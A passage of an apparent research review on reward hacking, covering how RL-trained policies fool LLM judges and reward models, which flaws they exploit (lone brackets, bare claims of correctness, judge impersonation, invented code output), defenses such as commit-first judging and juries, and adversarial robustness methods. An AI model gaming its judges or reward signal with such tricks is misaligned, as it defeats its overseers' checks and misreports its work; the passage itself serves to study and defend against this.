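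Qwen3-4B re-scored the answers from two of the exploited runs and accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 35% before training. Requiring both Qwen and Gemma to accept an answer lowered those figures to 54% and 61%. In one of the clean runs, Qwen's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell slightly, to 31%.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern using GRPO with separate, frozen judges. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges came from several families. Judges accepted more of the policy's answers after training in every case where Wang recorded acceptance, yet no combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points. Training the larger policy on correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about five points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when trained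 on correct answers, so the judges were not the only reason its accuracy stayed flat.

In Wang's results, wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters hardly raised the acceptance rate of a Llama judge, and in one case lowered it. Errors that had fooled larger Qwen judges partly transferred to Llama. A jury that included Llama would have caught many of these answers. However, Wang did not train a policy against both families at once, and the 2017 joint attack on three detectors succeeded without relying on transfer. A better single judge also helped. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%.

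All these policies were small, and Zhou's had little chance to reason. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a much more capable policy, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasoned at length about competition-level mathematics. A smaller Gemini model judged each answer eight times, and the reward was the average vote. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. This experiment shows that exploitation also occurs with larger models that reason. It doesn't show that a mixed jury of such models would fail, because averaging eight votes from one model reduces the randomness in its verdicts but not its consistent mistakes. Adding a critic rewarded for arguing against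 the answer kept the judge accurate for much longer.

Stronger judges not used in training may also miss the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies trained against one reasoning judge also learned to fool more capable judges that had not contributed to the reward.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

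Zhou's most effective remedy changed what the judge does before voting. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, under each of three procedures, accepted the trained policy's wrong answers on the 128-problem sample.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer as shown | 89% |
| Solve the problem independently, then score, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Write down an answer first, then accept only a match | 1.2% |

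The judge could see the policy's answer in all three cases. Under the second procedure, it could follow the policy's reasoning and present the result as its own. Under the third, called commit-first judging, it had to state its own answer before making any comparison, and 97% of the answers it stated were correct. The sample contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% means the judge accepted roughly one. In a larger test on all 1,319 problems, the judge saw the policy's answer only after solving the problem itself. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Llama improved almost as much when it committed first, and accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

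The improvement has a simple explanation. A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If it reaches its own answer independently of the one it is grading, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy refers to problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ. The 71.9% under the second procedure is far above the limit, which shows that the judge was not working independently despite the instruction to do so.

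Zhou also trained a policy with a reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of the policy's wrong answers on the audit sample. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

Some of the benefit may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems first had its thinking mode on and could write 2,048. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary judge the same token limit.

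A larger limitation is that the judge has to be able to solve the task. In Zhou's setup it could, because the policy was often the same model with its thinking turned off. The judge's own answers were 93% correct, so they could serve as an answer key. The advantage disappears on harder problems. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far the judges' pass rate exceeded the share of chosen programs that worked. Committing to an answer first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

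The method also needs answers that a judge can match, such as a number. Two correct essays will not match, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. The low false-positive rate depends on the judge and the policy making different mistakes. If they come from the same family or were trained on similar data, they may reach the same wrong answer, which training will then reward.

A jury of commit-first judges, which Zhou did not test, might reduce that risk, since a wrong answer would have to match the mistakes of several judges. But it would also reject more correct answers. If three judges each solved 93% of problems and erred independently, all three would reach the correct answer only about 80% of the time.

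In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested a single commit-first judge on small programming tasks and saw it both succeed and fail. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, in rounds that each built on the two highest-scoring programs so far. Half of the score came from tests visible during the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

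When the task was to merge overlapping intervals, 90 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly with an ordinary judge but failed the hidden tests, while none did with a commit-first judge. When the task was to parse written durations, the number of such programs rose from 37 and 41 with the ordinary judge to 50 and 75 with the commit-first judge. The judge's own solution to this second task passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs settled at exactly that level of correctness while their score reached 0.99.

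This is a small study by the founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators, and only two of its four tasks left any room for exploitation. The success on intervals may also have been partly luck. Gozel separately asked Opus to solve that task three times and it succeeded once, so another run might have started from a wrong solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it all three times. When Haiku was the ordinary judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, compared with 90 and 93 when Opus was. On this task, a model's general strength was a poor guide to which judge to trust. Twelve trial solutions per judge, at a cost of at most 15 pence, were a better guide.

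Developers who use standard tools are unlikely to get this protection by default. Gozel examined 24 judge configurations from eight popular evaluation frameworks, all for tasks where committing first makes sense, and none had the judge commit first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the proposed answer in view, which is similar to the procedure that still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

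## Which flaws a trained policy finds and keeps

Some judges mark a math answer as correct when it consists only of an opening curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". An attacker can try every string on a list, but a policy in training learns only from answers it happens to write. A list of a judge's weaknesses therefore doesn't show which of them training will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict this.

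### Exposure

Their prediction combines how often the policy writes a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. If the policy writes N answers per training step, a share p of them follow the pattern, and the judge's false-positive rate on the pattern is FPR, then the pattern earns on average

exposure = N · p · FPR

rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

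The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on math problems for 300 steps of 256 answers each. Unlike Zhou's judges, the seven judges in this study saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The study covered 14 kinds of pattern, including random characters, bare claims of correctness and text that imitates a system message. For each kind, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted a typical example across 471 problems.

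The original policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the patterns. They split the patterns into three groups, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples depending on its group. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so each pattern received each dose once, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it. Without this rotation, the patterns the policy wrote most might also have been the ones judges accepted most, making the two effects impossible to separate.

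The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 runs with seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge rose, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | Ability to separate exploited from unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
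| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of writing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The last column covers 24 of the runs and gives the chance that the predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. By this measure, the false-positive rate alone did nearly as well as exposure, so testing the judge is still a good way to find the dangerous patterns. Predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first also requires samples from the policy. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes.

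Lyu and colleagues also ran three controls without seeding, using the judge most vulnerable to these patterns. None showed exploitation in 300 steps, while all three matching runs with seeding did. A judge can therefore have serious flaws that a particular policy does not find in a run of this length. However, developers often fine-tune on text from other models, and that text could contain such patterns. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which cheating made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data and still reappeared during reinforcement learning.

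### A less accepted pattern that wins

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns at a time. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different winners. One run paired a claim that an "advanced algorithm" had shown the answer to be correct with a claim that certain theorems would prove it.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Expected rewards per step |
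|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of an algorithm | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge accepted claims of a proof more often than claims of an algorithm, but the policy exploited claims of an algorithm first, at step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly identified the pattern that the policy exploited first.

It also gave a rough idea of when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the number of steps before exploitation began was about 280 divided by the exposure, which suggests that a policy adopts a pattern after being rewarded for it a few hundred times. For the run in the table, this relationship predicted that exploitation would begin at step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. In the other two-pattern runs, exploitation also began earlier than the central prediction but within the range.

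Exposure does not predict which flaws the policy keeps. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the run with a different random seed, the policy began exploiting claims of an algorithm at step 50 and claims of a proof at step 70. By step 300, claims of a proof had replaced claims of an algorithm. At the start, the judge accepted only about a fifth of all answers, so answers with either pattern beat their group's average and GRPO reinforced them. Once most answers in most groups claimed an algorithm, the average approached that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could gain. In the first run, the policy had stopped writing claims of a proof by then, so no replacement followed.

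In six runs in the study, the policy exploited a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first. So the policy's habits matter most early in training, and the judge's false-positive rates matter more later. A short trial run could show developers a different flaw from the one that dominates a long run.

Blocking the pattern that a policy first exploited delayed exploitation only slightly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of the main runs with an added rule that rejected this pattern. In both, the policy exploited another pattern instead, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had without the block.

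### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, but not on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation on the hard problems and five showed none.

The likely reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

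√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.9. They accepted about 65% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. An accepted trick therefore influences training nearly three times as much on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

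To be exploited, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time becomes more common when the average acceptance rate is 20%, but less common when it is 65%. Adding this average to the prediction improved how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns, from 0.974 to 0.993. The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. But a policy most needs to learn from hard problems, so training only on easy ones to avoid exploitation would limit what it learns.

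Other training choices also affect how soon a policy exploits a flaw. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs in which policies with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to write programs in environments with deliberate loopholes. Policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. Policies reached that rate sooner when more answers were sampled per problem or when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. Some policies rarely cheated at first, then discovered a loophole and used it increasingly often. Lyu and colleagues kept most of these settings fixed, so their results support using exposure to rank flaws within one training setup, but not to compare different setups.

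### Judges that accept ordinary mistakes

A person would immediately notice the strings in Lyu and colleagues' study. By contrast, the policies in Wang's experiments exploited their judges with ordinary wrong solutions, without seeding. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. An AI agent classified 220 accepted answers for Wang, and the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 answers) or an arithmetic slip (54).

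These reference-free judges accepted many wrong solutions from the start. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about 76% of the 64 answers per step were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 27% of those, so about 13 wrong answers were rewarded per step. This number isn't directly comparable with the exposures above because these answers share no single pattern, but it shows why the policy could get rewards for wrong answers without finding a rare trick.

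Wang wanted to know whether the depth of exploitation depends on the judge itself or on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. The measure of depth was

(FPR late in training − FPR at the start) / (1 − FPR at the start)

so a judge whose false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60% has a depth of 0.5. The measure of the judge's accuracy was the chance that, before training, it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Wang also used this accuracy to calculate the gap, by comparing it with the share of problems the policy could solve.

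Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's accuracy (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (95% interval −0.80 to 0.34). Depth is therefore more clearly related to the judge's accuracy, but the difference between the two correlations had an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, and Wang concluded that the data could not formally separate the two explanations. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 12 combinations share policies and judges.

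The evidence on how quickly policies exploit their judges was also mixed. One planned comparison paired a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first pair had the larger gap, which should have slowed exploitation, but its policy fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 combinations, however, neither the gap nor the judge's accuracy clearly correlated with speed. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiments provide little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges.

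A judge's size was a poor predictor of its final depth across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

A judge can also be more accurate on ordinary answers yet easier to fool with a strange string. Lyu and colleagues compared a model with a version of it that developers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Developers choosing judges for a jury therefore need to test them on both ordinary mistakes and strange strings.

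### Errors that spread to new questions

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a judge's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an automatic checker for sums of decimal numbers and used it to train policies with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word. It still reasoned mostly correctly, but it stopped improving because nearly every answer earned a reward. When the keyword was "python", the policy wrote code followed by invented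 output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The keyword's effect depended on the behavior that came with it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and measured the accuracy of the policy's answers containing each phrase. Phrases that appeared in worse-than-average answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they faded during training even though the checker always accepted them, because the policy earned more reliable rewards by getting the sums right. This is further evidence that a policy may never exploit a flaw it rarely encounters.

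Other errors concern only a single task. Many programming tasks come with a few tests that some wrong programs pass. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on such tasks for 400 steps. Programs sampled before training predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). But the share of rewards that went to wrong programs did not grow during training. On new tasks, the main policy did only 0.2 percentage points worse than one trained with much stricter tests, and Zhang could rule out a difference of more than about 0.75 points. The models already made the same mistakes before training. When a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, they earned the same reward, so the rewards did not push the policy toward the wrong ones.

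Yue and Vance measured how far different errors spread to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. An answer the judge accepted earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The policies had mostly memorized accepted mistakes for individual questions.

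Errors carried over more when they were more general. Wrong answers that all the judges accepted carried over at about 26%, although Yue and Vance had to measure this against a different baseline. When they built a grader that usually rewarded wrong answers of five or more words, 67% of the effect carried over, because a policy can write a long answer to any question. In an extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

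### Twelve verdicts

A judge's mistaken rejections can spread in the same way. Yue and Vance found that a lenient judge taught policies to answer almost everything, so they made the judges stricter to teach the policies to admit uncertainty. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it gave a probability above 0.98 of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

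The Llama policy correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and this judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, the policy responded "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to name, so it had not forgotten them.

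A further experiment tested whether those few verdicts were the cause. It replaced the judge with a fixed list of the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals. Averaged over three runs each, the policy refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The twelve questions made up 1.6% of the training set, and the policy's refusal rate on ordinary test questions was similar in both cases (8% and 6%), so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the problem.

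The policies also exaggerated differences in how often the judges rejected correct answers. An OLMo judge at the strictest setting rejected 84% of the Llama policy's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained against that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of questions about present-day states.

This effect may depend on the task. Yue and Vance looked for similar categories in a set of open-ended requests. They did not proceed to training because the judges' mistaken rejections did not concentrate in any category.

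### What a jury changes

Yue and Vance combined five judges into a jury that decided by majority vote, and set the thresholds so that it accepted 35% of answers. After training, the Qwen policy refused questions about 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. With equally strict single judges, the refusal rates had been 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama, so the jury gave no protection. The judges tended to make the same errors. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

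The jury was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could use a more lenient threshold. Yue and Vance calculated that a jury accepting as many wrong answers as a single judge did at a medium setting would reject only two or four of the twelve capitals, depending on the policy. Single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a policy with this jury, but in their other runs, judges that rejected at most two of the twelve led to refusal rates of no more than 12%. The more lenient jury might therefore have prevented much of the damage.

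A much simpler grader did prevent most of it. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way refused 9% and 11% of the capitals and earned almost the same true reward on new questions as policies trained with the answer key. The method requires that agreement among the policy's samples be a reasonable sign that the answer is right. For Qwen on one dataset it was not, and the threshold had to be higher.

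For patterns that judges wrongly accept, exposure gives a rough way to predict what a jury would do. The false-positive rate in the formula becomes the rate at which the whole jury accepts the pattern. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the lone bracket made up 2.46% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, for an exposure of 4.3. Suppose a second judge that accepts the bracket on only 13% of problems also has to agree. The exposure is then at most

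256 × 0.0246 × 0.13 = 0.8

which is well below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs. If the two additional judges instead accept the bracket on 63% and 85% of problems, the exposure is still 2.3 even if their errors are independent, and it could be as high as 4.0 if they accept it on the same problems.

On this estimate, a jury helps most against a pattern that the policy rarely writes and at least one member reliably rejects. It helps much less against a pattern that every member tends to accept. Nobody has trained a policy against these juries, and the estimate leaves out two effects. First, a stricter jury accepts fewer ordinary answers, which makes each accepted trick more valuable, as on hard problems. Second, a pattern with low initial exposure can still take over later, as the claim of a proof did when it started at 0.89 and replaced another pattern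 by step 300.

Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples from each policy to measure exposure, about 5% of the answers in one training run. But this works only for patterns that someone has thought to look for. None of the policies in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may find patterns that nobody has thought to check.

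## Defenses that learn from the attacks

In adversarial training, a model learns from the images an attacker would find. This method has produced the most robust image classifiers available today, but ADP and the other broken ensembles did not use it. Researchers have since tried it on reward models, where the right answer is harder to know.

### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize a classifier's average loss L on its training images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

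min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the limit ε, that maximizes the loss, and in the outer problem the defender looks for the weights that minimize this maximum loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so each training step approximates it with a few iterations of projected gradient descent against the current weights, then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. The next step attacks the updated network, so the attack keeps adapting to the defense throughout training.

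RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Under this attack, an ordinary network's accuracy falls to 0%. The network that popularized adversarial training, from Madry and colleagues in 2017, reaches 44.0%. The top network, published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, reaches 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unaltered images. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original 50,000. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first.

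Years of attempts have not lowered these figures, but they remain upper bounds, because a better attack could find examples that AutoAttack misses. The second-ranked entry on RobustBench scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.1%.

A newer defense shows the same problem. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with a filter that preserves edges. On a small network without adversarial training, the filter alone gave 1.2% robust accuracy against an attack that averages over the noise. The noise alone gave 12.0%, and both together gave 18.9%, so here combining two weak defenses did give more than the sum of their separate results. Combined with adversarial training,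 the two steps appeared to raise a larger network from 58.3% to 67.2%. When the attack averaged over the noise, the 67.2% fell to 62.4%, which erased more than half of the gain. It is unclear whether their best model beats the leading defense, because Stalder and colleagues rank it second on AutoAttack in their abstract but claim an improvement of 0.6 points over the previous best in their introduction.

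Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in *VanillaBench* (2026), by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture. More data may not close the remaining gap in robust accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes evidence that robust accuracy levels off near 90% as networks and datasets grow, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The original labels of those images are no longer right, so training on them teaches the network mistakes.

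Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far even robust networks are from human perception. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a network confidently assigned to one class, then estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of a class. If almost any direction leads to an image the network classifies as a cat, every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust still had far more directions than real photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues describe this as a warm-up problem for alignment, and suspect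 that getting desirable behavior across all possible texts and images may be even harder.

### Noisy votes with a proof

Randomized smoothing is an ensemble whose members are all the same classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Although the members share the same flaws, the ensemble has a robustness guarantee that no ensemble built for diversity has offered.

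Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if one class is sufficiently more likely than the others under the noise, no change below a certain size can alter the result. With σ for the standard deviation of the noise, p_A for the winning class's share of the votes and p_B for the runner-up's, the guarantee holds for any L2 distortion smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If only p_A is known, the runner-up has at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

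Suppose σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. He et al. fooled their three combined detectors with an average distortion of 0.18. For this picture, the proof rules out every attack of that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The proof works because the noise around the original picture overlaps heavily with the noise around a slightly altered one. Whatever the classifier does, an attacker who moves the picture by a distance d can lower the winner's share to no less than

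Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

At d = 0.2, the 90% in the example can fall no lower than 68%, so "dog" still wins. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network also used random noise and votes, but nothing limited how quickly those votes could change.

p_A has to be estimated from a finite number of votes. If 100 votes all agree, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.38. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 0.62. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers the share.

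The guarantee covers only small distortions. An L2 distortion of 0.32, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 1.5 brightness levels, far less than the 8 that RobustBench allows. Other methods can prove robustness for the full 8 levels, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%, and it classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

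### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

Even if both methods succeed without diverse members, an ensemble might still improve on them. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Strength in Numbers* (2018) by averaging the predictions of two networks on CIFAR-10. They either trained each network on adversarial examples built against that network alone, or trained both networks on examples built against their average. The table shows robust accuracy after 500 steps of projected gradient descent, with the same limit of 8 brightness levels.

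| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network with about twice the parameters | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Adversarial training produced most of the gain, raising a single network's accuracy under attack from 4% to 44%. Combining two ordinary networks gave no improvement, although the pair had seemed fairly robust under a 20-step attack, which left it with 38% accuracy. Combining two separately trained networks was no better than using one larger network. Training the two together added five more percentage points.

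This is probably because joint training uses the kind of attack the ensemble will later face. A network trained alone learns from images that fool it, and those may differ from the images that fool the pair. Joint training also let the members specialize. In an ensemble of four, the strongest attacks left individual members with 24% to 44% accuracy and the whole ensemble with about 50%. But Grefenstette and colleagues saw almost no benefit from using four members instead of two. They also tested with attacks from 2018, so AutoAttack might lower all of these figures.

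Two of the top ten entries on the current leaderboard use ensembles differently, combining a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one. They classify about 95% of unaltered images correctly, some two points more than the best single networks, and keep 68% to 70% robust accuracy. This recovers part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training but does not increase robustness.

### Adversarial training for reward models

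A reward model could learn from attacks in the same way if developers find outputs it overrates, label them as bad and retrain it. The labels are harder to get than in image classification, where a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog and keeps its label. A policy can write anything, so someone has to check whether an unusual answer with a high score is overrated or actually good.

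Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model to make that decision. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write answers that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. With R₁ for the target's score, R₂ for the second model's and T for the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, the adversarial policy earns

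R₁ − λ·R₂ if R₁ > T

R₁ − C otherwise

The weight λ is usually above 1, and the constant C is large enough that falling below the threshold is always worse than staying above it. All scores are normalized to a mean of 0. With λ = 2 and T = 0, an answer that scores 1.5 with the target and −1 with the second model earns 3.5.

After this training, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the answers on which the two models disagreed far more than they do on ordinary text. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that the target rated above average, and marked the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

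The attack was very effective, even on top-ranked reward models. The table shows how often the target model ranked the adversarial answer above the ordinary one while the evaluator ranked them the other way round.

| Target reward model | Human evaluators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
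| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation. The 24% in the last column may mean that the adversarial answers fooled Llama 405B too. Simply training a policy for three times as long as was useful produced far fewer failures, 18% to 24% according to human evaluators.

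Attacks hardly transferred between the three models, partly because of how the attacks were trained, so this result supports ensembles less than it seems to. Llama-Nemotron was the second model in the attacks on the other two, and the adversarial policy got more reward when Llama-Nemotron gave its answers low scores. An attacker who wanted to beat all three would reward high scores from Llama-Nemotron instead.

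Bukharin and colleagues tested the retraining by using 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of the same size. Policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with the mean of an ensemble or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The method took about three times as much compute as standard training, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

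The method can miss errors that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, an answer that scores 1.5 with both models earns 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5, so the adversarial policy learns to avoid it. If that answer is bad, it never reaches the retraining data. The rise in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues saw would probably survive this kind of hardening, since most of their reward models encouraged it. That the attack fails after two rounds therefore shows that the hardened model no longer has flaws detectable by comparing it with a similar second model, but reveals little about flaws that both models have.

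Joint training of image ensembles involved searching for inputs that fooled all the members at once. Doing the same for reward models would require correct labels from outside the ensemble, such as from people or a program that checks answers.

### Something like a certificate

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a certified radius from randomized smoothing. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model gets this sign wrong, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped.

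They considered only changes to the last layer, which turns a list of internal features h into a score by taking a weighted sum. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage A_j of answer j is its score minus the group's average. Changing the weights by a vector v then changes the advantage by v · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. The smallest change that can flip the sign has length

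Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

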